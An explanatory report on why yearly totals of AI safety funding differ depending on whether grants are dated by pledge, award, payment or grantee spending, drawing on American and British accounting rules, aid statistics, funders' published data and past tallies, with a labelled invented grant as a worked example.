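# Commitments, payments and reporting delays in yearly totals of AI safety funding

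## When does money for AI safety count as given?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Companies and governments fund some of it, and philanthropists fund much of the rest. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It has directed about $7 billion to all its causes since 2014, nearly all of it from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, also names the investor Jaan Tallinn, the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies as funders.

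People add up AI safety funding for different reasons. Coefficient Giving does it to show how fast its grantmaking is growing. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $168 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and, on current course, more than $1 billion in 2026. Donors want to know whether the field still needs their money, and charities want to know whether they can afford to hire. Critics total the money to argue about influence. Fortune (2025) cites the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who counts more than $1 billion from a small circle of donors. A cumulative total like hers needs a rule for what counts as a gift, and a yearly total also needs a rule for when the gift counts. A tally, an estimate of the whole field's funding built from several funders' figures, depends on each funder's choice of date.

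### One grant and its dates

Suppose a donor announces in October 2023 that she will give $50 million to AI safety over the next few years. On 12 December 2024, after a year of talks with research groups, her foundation approves $12 million for one of them, an American nonprofit lab. The grant term, the period the grant is meant to cover, is the calendar years 2025 to 2027. The foundation pays $5 million on 3 January 2025, $4 million in January 2026 and $3 million in January 2027. The lab hires more slowly than planned. It spends $2 million in 2025, $4 million in 2026, $5 million in 2027 and, with the foundation's permission, the last $1 million in 2028. The foundation adds the grant to its online database in April 2025.

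The grant is invented, but its delays are typical. For example, the 22 days between approval and first payment match the 2024 median for American nonprofits in Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*.

Here is where each way of dating the grant puts the money, in millions of dollars:

| Convention | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of pledge | 12 | | | | | |
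| Award-year basis | | 12 | | | | |
| Spread basis, equal shares | | | 4 | 4 | 4 | |
| Disbursement | | | 5 | 4 | 3 | |
| Grantee spending | | | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The award-year basis counts the whole of a grant in the year the funder committed it. A spread basis divides the grant among the years of its term by a stated rule, here the simplest one. Every row adds up to $12 million, but the figure for 2025 is zero, $2 million, $4 million or $5 million, depending on the basis.

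### Pledge and commitment

A pledge is a donor's public statement that she will give money, made before she has approved any particular grant. A commitment, also called an award, is a funder's approval of a stated sum for a stated recipient. The $50 million of October 2023 is a pledge because it has no recipient yet, and the $12 million of December 2024 is a commitment.

Foreign-aid reporting makes much the same distinction. The International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI) maintains a data standard for publishing aid spending. The standard's list of transaction types describes a pledge as "indicative, non-binding advice" of a future commitment, and a commitment as a firm, written obligation to provide a specified amount for specific purposes.

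Some donor governments use "commitment" more loosely, to include political pledges, as OECD's *Commitments' interpretation and reporting practice of selected DAC members* (2022) records. Coefficient Giving has done something similar in global health. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026), it promised money for programmes that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, will recommend. The individual grants for $1.5 billion of that sum do not exist yet, so it is a pledge in the sense used here. The other $2 billion, for malaria, is harder to classify, because Coefficient Giving will give it to GiveWell, a named recipient, which will then choose where it goes.

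The difference between money promised and money paid can be large. Coefficient Giving had promised $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and by 30 November it had funded 30 of the recommended grants, worth about $373.4 million. Yet a forum post about the July promise was titled *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. Some pledges don't specify a dollar amount. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic say they will give away 80% of their equity. The value of that pledge changes with the share price.

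Even a commitment can have two possible dates. At Coefficient Giving, senior staff first give a grant "conditional approval", then recommend it to a funding partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which runs legal checks and formally approves it. Coefficient Giving cannot legally guarantee the money before the formal approval, but more than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants end up funded. The choice of date therefore hardly affects the amount, but it can move a grant from December to January, and so into the next year's total.

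A conditional grant is a grant, or part of one, that the funder owes only if the recipient meets stated conditions, and it is unrelated to conditional approval. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, the $160 million it approved for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is partly conditional. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. Someone compiling totals by award year has to decide whether to enter $160 million or $108 million, a difference of almost a third of the grant.

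### Commitment and disbursement

A disbursement is a payment from funder to recipient. OECD's *ODA* (2024), a guide to official development assistance, explains that commitments measure what donors intend, while disbursements show actual payments and give a better picture of aid as the recipient sees it. Aid statisticians record the full amount of a multi-year commitment in the year it is signed, so an increase in aid budgets appears in the payment figures only a few years later.

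When a funder pays the whole grant at once, the gap between approval and payment is a matter of weeks. Coefficient Giving's medians for 2024 were 22 days for American nonprofits and individuals, 40 for international nonprofits, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities abroad. These figures are rough because its page counts from formal approval in one place and from the earlier conditional approval in another. At that pace, a grant to an American nonprofit is paid in the next calendar year only if it is approved after about 9 December, and a grant to a foreign university only if it is approved after mid-October.

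Gaps of years between award and payment arise because grants are paid in instalments, and multi-year grants are common among the field's larger recipients. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Counting by award year puts each sum in a single year, whatever the payment schedule.

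### Disbursement and grantee spending

Grantee spending is the recipient's use of the money for salaries, computing and other costs. IATI's *Transaction* similarly separates a disbursement, which is a transfer to another organisation, from an expenditure, which is spending on goods, services and overheads.

A recipient may hold money in its bank account between receiving it and spending it. By the end of 2025, the invented lab has received $5 million and spent $2 million, so it holds $3 million in cash, and the foundation still owes it $7 million. Of the $12 million counted in 2024 by award year, $10 million has not yet paid for any work.

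The grant term does not settle when the money is spent either. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains that most awards have a start date, before which the recipient may not use the money, and a termination date. A recipient with unspent money from a restricted grant, meaning one tied to a particular project, must return it or ask for an extension. Some awards have no termination date, so the recipient can keep working on the project until the money runs out. The same page also uses "committed" in another sense, for money that the *grantee* has signed a contract to spend, such as a purchase order, which concerns the grantee's accounts rather than the funder's decision.

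Regranting can cause the same money to be counted twice. Coefficient Giving's base funding for Resolution includes a small budget for supporting other people's research. When Resolution passes that money on, it is disbursed a second time but pays for work only once. Anyone adding up payments across organisations has to exclude the second transfer.

### Publication runs on a separate clock

The reporting lag is the time between a commitment and its appearance in public data. For the invented grant, it is about four months. A tally for 2024 compiled in February 2025 therefore misses the $12 million, while one compiled in May includes it. A compiler who dates grants by when they appeared in the database makes a different error, crediting this one to 2025.

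Funders' reporting delays start at different points. Coefficient Giving promises in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* to add most grants to its database within a few months of making them. Staff sometimes wait for the recipient to announce the grant first, and in rare cases they keep a grant private because publicity could endanger the recipient or undermine its work. The Ford Foundation, a large general-purpose American foundation, says in its *Grants database FAQs* that it lists a grant only after the first payment, so a late first payment also delays the entry.

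Recipients announce funding on their own schedules, sometimes the year after it was committed. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, announced on 14 January 2026 that it had secured more than $30 million in funding commitments during 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). On an award-year basis, that money counts toward 2025.

### How the stages fit together

Outstanding commitments are money that a funder has committed but not yet paid. The idea is standard in pooled aid funds, where a commitment "may be paid or pending payment", in the wording of the MPTF Office's *UN pooled funding key concepts and terms*. A simple identity ties the outstanding amount to everything else:

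*outstanding commitments at year end = outstanding commitments at the start + new commitments − disbursements − cancellations*

For the invented grant, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Outstanding at start | New commitments | Disbursements | Cancellations | Outstanding at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 2025 | 12 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| 2026 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2027 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

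This table omits the pledge because a pledge creates no commitment. It also omits grantee spending because that happens after the money has left the funder.

Suppose instead that the foundation had made the last $3 million conditional on hiring. The lab fills only some of its posts, so in 2027 the foundation pays $2 million and cancels $1 million. The outstanding balance still falls to zero (3 + 0 − 2 − 1 = 0), but the $12 million that an award-year count recorded for 2024 is now $1 million too high. The compiler can either revise the 2024 figure or enter minus $1 million in 2027. IATI's *Budgets* prescribes further positive or negative entries, so that all entries add up to the current commitment, and the OECD found that ten donor countries reported some negative commitments between 2019 and 2021. If the lab instead returns money it has already received, the refund counts as both a negative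 disbursement and a cancellation of the same size, so the outstanding balance does not change.

If a funder publishes its new commitments, cancellations and outstanding balance, readers can also use the identity to calculate its payments. The invented foundation made no new commitments in 2025 and its balance fell from $12 million to $7 million, so it must have paid out $5 million. Without the balances, readers can infer very little about a year's payments from that year's commitments.

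### What a yearly total is for

None of these dates is the correct one in general. It depends on which of three questions someone wants the total to answer.

Commitments show what funders decided, and they are the first figures to change when a funder changes its mind. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. That is good evidence of a change in the funder's ambitions, but not of how much research took place that month.

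A yearly total can also measure what recipients received, which requires counting disbursements. Coefficient Giving argues that money in hand today is worth more to organisations than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. A total by award year counts both the same way.

The last question is how much work the money paid for. Only grantee spending measures this directly, but it is also the hardest figure for an outsider to get. Coefficient Giving, for example, does not by default ask its grantees for formal written reports. A compiler who wants to estimate the work done will often have to use a spread basis instead. For the invented lab in 2025, equal shares give $4 million, twice what it spent.

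## How do accounting rules and other spending trackers date multi-year grants?

Under American accounting rules, a funder that promises an ordinary multi-year grant, one without conditions, records nearly all of the expense in the year of the promise, even if it will pay the cash over several years. The recipient records the income the same way. If the grant is conditional, both wait until the recipient has met the conditions. A funder's accounts can therefore resemble either a count of grants by award year or a count of grantee spending, depending on the terms of its grants.

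### Promises under the American rules

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes accounting rules for American companies and nonprofits. Its rules on gifts are in subtopic 958-605 of its codification, and *Accounting Standards Update No. 2018-08* (2018) rewrote the test for whether a gift is conditional. The rules cover "promises to give", which are closer to commitments than to pledges because they have a particular recipient. An intention to give does not count. In FASB's example, a woman tells her church that she has included it in her will. The church records nothing then, because she can still change the will. It records the income only after she has died and a court has declared the will valid.

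According to PwC's *The basic accounting*, part of the accounting firm's guide for nonprofits, the giver records an expense and the recipient records income in the period when the giver makes the promise and the recipient accepts it, regardless of when the cash is paid. The hypothetical foundation from the previous section approved its $12 million grant on 12 December 2024. Both sides record the grant in 2024 if the lab accepts it before the new year, or in 2025 if the foundation doesn't send its letter until January.

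A payment called a grant falls outside these rules if the funder gets something of matching value in return. It is then a purchase, and other accounting rules determine its date. FASB contrasts two research deals. In the first, a university wins a federal grant, keeps the rights to its findings and may publish them. This is a contribution, even though the university must send the government a summary. In the second, a local government pays a nonprofit to study the benefits of a longer school year and keeps all rights to the study, so it is buying research. Neither a benefit to the general public nor the funder's satisfaction at advancing its mission counts as a return. A foundation that funds safety research is therefore normally making a contribution if the lab owns and publishes the work.

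### What makes a grant conditional

Under FASB's rules, a grant is conditional only if the agreement meets two requirements. It must set a barrier that the recipient has to overcome before it is entitled to the money, and it must either give the giver a right to reclaim what it has already paid or release the giver from paying the rest. Some foundations include a right to reclaim money in every agreement as standard wording. If there is no barrier, the grant is still unconditional, and the recipient records all of it immediately.

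Deciding what counts as a barrier takes judgement. Measurable targets suggest a barrier, as do outside events, such as the giver's net worth reaching a stated level, and terms that limit how the recipient does the work, such as a requirement to hire a named professor or follow set rules on allowable costs. A requirement to submit an annual report is usually administrative and not a barrier. Restricting a grant to one project or period does not create a barrier either, because it limits what the money is for but not the recipient's right to it. If the agreement is ambiguous and the giver cannot clarify it, accountants presume that the grant is conditional.

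The recipient's chance of meeting a condition doesn't affect when accountants record a grant. Under the older rule, they treated a promise as unconditional if the chance of the recipient missing the condition was remote, but FASB removed that exception in 2018. In one of FASB's examples, a foundation promises a nonprofit $400,000 to train 8,000 disabled veterans in a year, paying $100,000 for each quarter in which the nonprofit trains at least 2,000. Accountants record each $100,000 only when the nonprofit meets that quarter's target, however confident everyone is that it will.

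A condition can also be met in stages. Suppose a funder promises to match other donations dollar for dollar, up to $100,000 over six months. If other donors give $10,000 in the first month, $10,000 of the promise becomes unconditional, and the recipient records that amount.

With a conditional grant, a funder can pay cash before it records an expense. PwC's *Conditions on contributions* describes a foundation that promises an opera company $100,000 if the company raises the same amount elsewhere, and pays $50,000 in advance. The opera company books the $50,000 as a refundable advance, which is a liability, and the foundation books it as money the company owes back. Neither records a gift until the company reaches its target. Both then record the full $100,000, although half was paid earlier and half is still unpaid.

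Some grants are partly conditional. PwC gives the example of a $10 million gift for a new hospital wing, with $5 million paid at signing and $5 million due once the building is finished and certified for occupation. The hospital records each half in its own period. The partly conditional grant to Resolution raises the same question of how to divide the total.

### One grant in both sets of books

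The invented grant, paid in three January instalments of $5 million, $4 million and $3 million, shows how these rules affect a yearly figure. In the first case, the grant has no conditions and the lab accepts it before the end of 2024.

The figure for 2024 is slightly below $12 million, because a dollar due in two years is worth less than a dollar today. PwC explains that a recipient normally values money due more than a year after the promise at its present value, meaning the sum that would grow to the promised amount by the payment date at a chosen interest rate. At 5%, and treating each January payment as if it fell on the last day of December, the calculation in millions of dollars is:

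*5 + 4 ÷ 1.05 + 3 ÷ 1.05² = 5 + 3.81 + 2.72 = 11.53*

The recipient chooses the rate when it first records the promise and does not revise it later, unless it has elected to keep restating the promise at fair value. As the payment dates approach, the amount due grows towards its face value, and the recipient reports that growth as further contribution income. If the foundation measures its debt in the same way, the two sets of books mirror each other (in millions of dollars):

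| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation's expense | 11.53 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Lab's income | 11.53 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Cash paid | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Still owed at year end | 11.53 | 6.86 | 3.00 | 0 |

Discounting moves only $0.47 million out of 2024, about 4% of the grant. It would move more if the term were longer or the rate higher. The lab could also record less if it doubted that it would receive the full amount. In another of PwC's examples, a nonprofit is promised $100 in five years but expects to collect only $70. It records $50, the present value of that $70.

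If this grant were the lab's only income, the lab would report $11.53 million of income in 2024, before spending any of the money. It would then report a deficit in each of the next four years, including one of about $1.7 million in 2025, when it receives $5 million in cash and spends $2 million. These deficits would not mean that the lab was in financial trouble. The lab usually indicates this in its accounts by listing unpaid instalments among its assets "with donor restrictions", since it cannot use the money until it arrives.

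Now change the terms. Suppose the last $3 million depends on hiring, at $1 million for each of three senior researchers who start by the end of 2026, and the lab manages to hire two of them during that year. Or suppose instead that the foundation will cover only costs that meet detailed spending rules, and can reclaim whatever the lab does not spend that way. FASB treats a federal medical research grant on such terms as conditional, and the hospital that receives it records income as it incurs the qualifying costs. For the invented lab, whose spending all qualifies, the three versions look like this in both sets of books (in millions of dollars):

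| Terms of the grant | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 11.53 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Last $3 million depends on hiring | 8.81 | 0.19 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Pays only for qualifying costs | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 12 |

If the grant has no conditions, the accounts nearly match an award-year count. If it pays only for qualifying costs, they match the grantee's spending exactly, and the lab records the cash it has received but not yet spent ($3 million at the end of 2025) as a refundable advance. In the hiring version, the accounts don't include the $1 million for the researcher who never started, so they need no correction, unlike an award-year count that entered $12 million in 2024.

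None of the three versions spreads the grant evenly over its term, at $4 million a year. Under FASB's rules, the passage of time alone is not a condition, so a smooth three-year pattern in American accounts suggests that the recipient met conditions in stages or received a series of separate grants.

The 2018 revision also makes it harder to compare older years with newer ones. FASB expected more grants to count as conditional, which would move income and expense into later years, but FASB did not ask anyone to restate earlier results. Most recipients had to apply the new rules to financial years beginning after 15 December 2018, and most givers a year later, although either could start early. A lab and its funder could therefore have correctly recorded the same new 2019 grant in different years.

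### The British rule

Britain's basic rule for charities is similar. The Charities SORP-Making Body's *Charities SORP 2026* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the statement of recommended practice for charities that prepare accounts under the main UK and Irish accounting standard. If a charity promises a multi-year grant and cannot realistically avoid paying, it immediately records the full amount as a liability and an expense, discounted if the difference is material. Paying in instalments over several years does not by itself make a grant conditional.

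The trustees' decision to make a grant creates a liability only if they also tell the recipient before the end of the financial year, and specifically enough for the recipient to expect the money. A formal written offer normally meets these conditions. General statements about future plans, such as an aim to relieve famine in some region, normally create no liability, because the charity can still decide whether and how to carry them out. An announced pledge that names no recipient would stay out of the accounts for the same reason.

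The British rule is more explicit than the American one about yearly reviews. A funder does not record later instalments at the start if the grant agreement explains that they depend on the recipient's performance and that the funder can end the funding after each review, provided the review could really change what it pays. For the invented grant, a British charity with such a review would record $5 million in 2024 instead of about $11.5 million. A clause that excuses the charity from paying if it runs out of money would not normally let it leave out the later instalments, because the charity does not choose whether it runs out.

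American and British rules differ most clearly on matching grants. Suppose the foundation promises the last $3 million only if the lab raises $3 million from other donors, and everyone expects the lab to succeed. An American foundation doesn't record that promise until the lab raises the money, because FASB's rules disregard the likelihood of success. A British charity records it at the outset if payment is probable, because the condition is outside the charity's control. The same $3 million promise can therefore appear in 2024 in British accounts and in 2026 in American ones.

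Readers can still work out the original commitments from British accounts. A charity has to publish the opening balance of its recognised funding commitments, the additions, the amounts charged against the balance, any unused amounts it reversed, and the closing balance. Apart from adjustments for discounting, these are the terms of the outstanding-commitments identity in the previous section. For commitments not included in its liabilities, the charity must describe what it promised, over what period and on what conditions, and how it will fund them.

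### Two totals from one tax return

American private foundations, charities that usually give away the money of one family or company, also file a yearly tax return called Form 990-PF. It lists the grants a foundation paid during the year separately from those it approved for future payment. In Intuit's tax software, for example, the preparer enters each grant's recipient, amount and purpose, and ticks a box marked "Approved for future payment" if it applies.

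The invented foundation's 2024 return would therefore show two totals, with nothing paid to the lab and $12 million approved for future payment. Its audited accounts for that year would record the same grant as an expense of $11.53 million.

The list of payments is easier to use. It shows $5 million, $4 million and $3 million over the next three years, so adding up the payment lists from 2024 to 2027 gives $12 million, the correct total for disbursements. Adding both lists in each return would count the grant twice, once when the foundation approved it and again as it paid it, for a total of $24 million.

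A foundation's list of future payments might include only the grants it approved that year, or it might include every balance it still owes. In 2025 the invented foundation would list nothing for the lab under the first method and $7 million under the second. A compiler can usually tell which method a foundation uses by checking whether the same grant reappears in later returns. If the list shows the whole outstanding balance, the year's new commitments, net of cancellations, equal the year's payments plus the change in the balance.

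### Aid statistics

Governments that give foreign aid face the same problem on a much larger scale, so the OECD publishes commitments and disbursements as separate series. The commitments series counts awards in the year they are made, much as American accounts do for unconditional grants, but does not discount them to present value. Some donor countries record cancellations as negative commitments, so a year's total can combine new awards with cancellations of old ones.

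Publishing two series also lets readers check one against the other. If commitments jumped and disbursements did not rise to match over the following years, that would suggest donors were paying more slowly than usual, cancelling awards or signing longer ones. Accounts alone are much less useful for this, because a funder's recorded expense may rise when it makes new promises or when recipients meet conditions on earlier grants.

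### The reasons behind the rules

FASB dates a grant by when the recipient becomes entitled to it. Until the recipient overcomes the barrier, it has no right to keep the money, so neither side has a completed gift to record. FASB revised its rules in 2018 partly because accountants had been classifying similar grants differently, most often those from governments, and their choices changed the year in which the income appeared.

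Under British accounting rules, a charity owes a multi-year grant once it can no longer realistically back out. A formal written offer creates this obligation, even if the last payment is years away, unless the charity keeps a real power to stop paying.

The OECD wants its figures to show both what donors intend and what recipient countries experience, and no single date can do both.

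## What do AI safety funders and published tallies count in a year?

AI safety funders mostly publish the sums they have decided to give, and rarely the sums they have paid. They also describe these decisions in different terms. Coefficient Giving reports what it "committed". Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, lists a "Date of Award" for each grant in its public *Grants Database*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which runs grant rounds with money from Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz, announces what its reviewers have recommended. Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors, reports what it has "directed". The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made mostly small grants from 2017 until it closed in August 2026, published payout amounts.

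Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the crowdfunding platform Manifund last updated on 1 November, collects much of the detail. The four funders compare as follows:

| Funder | Wording | Date that decides the year | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | "committed"; "Date of Award" | Month of award | Commitment |
| SFF | "recommended" | Year of the grant round | Commitment, although SFF's donors can still withdraw |
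| LTFF | Payout amount | Quarter of the grant round | Disbursement |
| Longview | "directed" | Unspecified | Commitment or disbursement |

### One date and one amount per grant

Coefficient Giving matters most to any total because of its size, but its public data include little information about timing. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it listed each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, a copy of the publicly downloadable file, has the same five fields. Good Ventures uses nearly identical columns but dates grants only by month. None of the three has a field for the grant term or payment schedule, and the data don't identify which grants Coefficient Giving pays in instalments.

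A grant's term appears only in its description, if at all. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists an award of $11,955,246 in January 2021 to CHAI, an AI safety research centre, and the description says the money is for five years. Anyone working from the download would count almost $12 million in 2021 and nothing from this grant in the next four years, whereas spreading it evenly would give about $2.4 million a year. Similarly, only the description in Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* (2024) mentions that the $2,160,000 awarded in April 2024 covers three years.

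Both records also include a note that the amount changed later, in April 2024 for CHAI and July 2025 for FAR.AI. The new amount is still listed under the original award date. If the CHAI update added money, the 2021 total now includes money that Open Philanthropy decided to give in 2024. Two people could correctly total grants by award year and get different figures for 2021 because one downloaded the file before the update and the other after it.

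Descriptions are harder to find for recent grants. Coefficient Giving wrote a summary page for most grants only from 2012 to mid-2025, and its grants have since become much larger. Most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks, the programme that includes AI safety, date from 2026. Coefficient Giving mentioned the length of some of these grants in a blog post, such as two years for Redwood Research and three years for Epoch AI. For the rest, anyone compiling a yearly total has to find the length in the recipient's announcement or guess it.

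Some entries combine several grants under one date. An entry for April 2022 lists $16,604,737 for "AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems", with a cause area in the recipient column. The combined grants may have had different terms.

Other foundations publish each grant's term. The Gates Foundation (2021) lists a "committed amount" and a duration in months, for example $301,536 over 14 months for a grant dated September 2021. If the term began that month and the money is spread evenly, four fourteenths of it (about $86,000) falls in 2021 and the rest in 2022. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* gives a year, an amount and a 12-month term for each of two grants to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. With these fields, a computer can spread every grant in a database across years without anyone reading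 descriptions.

### Recommended, paid out and directed

SFF's figure for a year is the sum of its recommendations in that year's rounds. In 2025 it recommended $34.33 million across 88 grants. For the main round of 2026, Manifund quotes two totals from SFF's page, $63.13 million recommended and $63.64 million "expected to be distributed" in association with the round. Anyone compiling a yearly total has to choose between these slightly different figures.

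A recommendation can also fail to become a payment. On 3 October 2026, three days after announcing the round, SFF withdrew one recommendation, and its donors declined to pay the remainder. The recipient had already received a "Speculation Grant", one of the faster grants that SFF makes between rounds. By mid-October SFF had lowered the recommended total by $1.45 million, so the figure it first announced was about 2% too high.

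The LTFF comes closest to counting payments. EA Funds, which ran it, set up a public database of payouts and planned to add each payout soon after making it. LTFF grants were typically between $10,000 and $150,000, so counting each one in a single year barely distorts the field's total. Missing entries are a bigger problem, since the database lists 700 LTFF grants worth $30.6 million, while EA Funds' payout chart shows 823 worth $35.5 million. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the announcement of the LTFF's successor, supports the higher count, reporting more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million. For 2025 alone, the database and the chart both show $1,156,340.

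Longview directed more than $75 million in 2025, of which more than $60 million went to AI safety. Much of this money belongs to the donors it advises, so "directed" could mean that Longview recommended a grant, that the donor decided to make it, or that the money was paid. Outsiders cannot work out from a list of grants which of these the total counts, because Longview sends the reports on its private funds only to donors, as it explains in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

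Whether a tally counts commitments, grant agreements or payments makes a big difference for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI. According to a September 2026 Inside Philanthropy report cited by Manifund, the foundation had announced commitments of $815 million across all its causes, approved grant agreements worth more than $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million, about a quarter of its commitments. The foundation counts approved agreements towards its goal of $1 billion in a year.

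### Farquhar's count of work done, 2014 to 2016

People who compile tallies have to combine these figures. In an early estimate, made in 2017 for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), Sebastian Farquhar took the unusual approach of trying to count money "at the time of the work" instead of when a funder announced it or set it aside. He included the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines.

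Budgets don't solve the problem for university researchers on multi-year grants. In 2015 the field had just received its first large batch of these grants. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), FLI planned to award about $6 million of it in a first round, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 so that FLI could fund more proposals. FLI chose 37 projects.

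Farquhar assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015, 37% of their money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. He took these shares from aggregate data and allowed for the months that money usually needs to pass through a university's administration. He warned that the schedule would be wrong for individual grants. Applied to the full $7.2 million or so, it gives the following, in millions of dollars:

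| Convention | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award-year basis | 7.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Farquhar's schedule | 0 | 2.66 | 2.23 | 2.30 |

His shares are close to equal thirds with a delay, which fits Musk's requirement that FLI disburse the gift evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. The rule also lengthened some grants. FLI could not use its whole budget if it funded many one- or two-year projects, so Open Philanthropy suggested that some applicants spread their work over a longer period, and many agreed.

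Farquhar's totals were $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, so spending roughly doubled each year. If all the FLI grants fell within his definition, counting them in 2015, the year they were awarded, would raise that year's total to about $10.5 million and cut the 2016 total to $3.9 million. Spending would then appear to grow sixfold in 2015 and fall by more than 60% in 2016. The true effect is smaller, because some FLI projects, such as one on autonomous weapons, probably fell outside his definition.

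His approach also helped him foresee a possible "funding cliff" when the academic grants then running ended in 2018. Counting grants by award year would have shown the drop in 2016, when the grantees had not yet spent most of their money.

The forecast for 2017 is less reliable, and Farquhar called it "a very loose guess". He gives $9.09 million in his table and $10.5 million in his text. Most of the difference probably comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation. Farquhar listed its 2017 spending as "tbd" in the table but assumed $1 million for it in his charts. That would leave about $0.4 million unexplained. Growth in 2017 would be 39% using the lower forecast and 60% using the higher one.

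Work at companies is no easier to count. Farquhar estimated how much time company researchers spent on safety and valued it at roughly $300,000 per person per year. His 2016 industry figure of $1.6 million therefore represents a little over five person-years of work. He noted that most of the new safety staff at Google DeepMind, the largest company team, arrived right at the end of 2016, so the figure may include months before they started.

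This tally comes closest of any published to measuring how much work the money paid for, but its totals are now only of historical interest. The whole field spent less than $10 million in 2016. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an AI safety institute, 12 days after a first conversation.

### Todd's average for 2019

Three years later, Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours used a simpler method. In *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?*, he estimated that the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to give where money does the most good, was spending $40 million a year on risks from AI in 2019. Most of the data came from Open Philanthropy's grants database. He averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019 because they were "lumpy" and often ran for three years or more.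 He then guessed that other donors gave a total of $30 million a year across several long-term causes, and allocated part of that to AI.

An average over three years is a spread basis in disguise. Write *A* for the awards made in a year:

*figure for 2019 = (A₂₀₁₇ + A₂₀₁₈ + A₂₀₁₉) ÷ 3*

A three-year trailing average counts a third of each grant in the year of its award and a third in each of the next two years, as if every grant had a three-year term. That is too long for a one-year grant and too short for CHAI's five-year grant, but it avoids the need to look up thousands of terms. The average also lags behind changes in awards. If awards rise by the same amount each year, the average for 2019 equals the total awarded in 2018.

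Todd's number estimates the usual level of funding around 2019, which suits his comparison of AI with causes such as global health and farm animal welfare. It isn't suited to measuring growth from one year to the next, because consecutive three-year averages share two years.

### Award-year totals to 2024

An online overview of AI safety funding, last updated in January 2025, gives a longer series. It adds up grants from the major funders for 2014 to 2024, mostly by award year. Its author attributed the large swings in Open Philanthropy's totals to multi-year grants, citing CHAI as an example, and estimated that the field's funding grew by an average of about $13 million a year.

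A reader who wanted to check the smoothing in the chart copied out the yearly totals from an earlier version. The second row below applies Todd's three-year average to them. All figures are in millions of dollars:

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award-year total | 1.2 | 6.6 | 43.2 | 4.3 | 63.8 | 19.6 | 90.8 | 118.7 |
| Average with the two years before | | | 17.0 | 18.0 | 37.1 | 29.2 | 58.1 | 76.4 |

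The entry for 2015 is $1,186,000, exactly the sum Open Philanthropy added to FLI's round. Farquhar counted none of that money before 2016. The award-year total fell by 90% in 2018 and then rose almost fifteenfold in 2019, but the amount of research almost certainly didn't change that much. The average for 2019 is $37.1 million, close to Todd's $40 million. The agreement is partly luck because the two estimates cover different donors, but both smooth out the same grants across years.

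The average yearly increase of $13 million needs care too. If it is the plain mean of the year-to-year changes, everything between the first and last years cancels out:

*average increase = (last year − first year) ÷ number of steps*

A single multi-year grant can therefore change the average yearly increase if it is counted in the last year, but not if it is counted in a middle year. In the earlier version of the series, the average increase from 2015 to 2020 is $3.7 million a year. Extending the period to 2021 raises it to $14.9 million.

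Open Philanthropy used to give money to the LTFF, which then made its own grants. The overview counts only the LTFF's grants, so this money appears in the year the LTFF granted it, which may be later than the year Open Philanthropy decided to give it.

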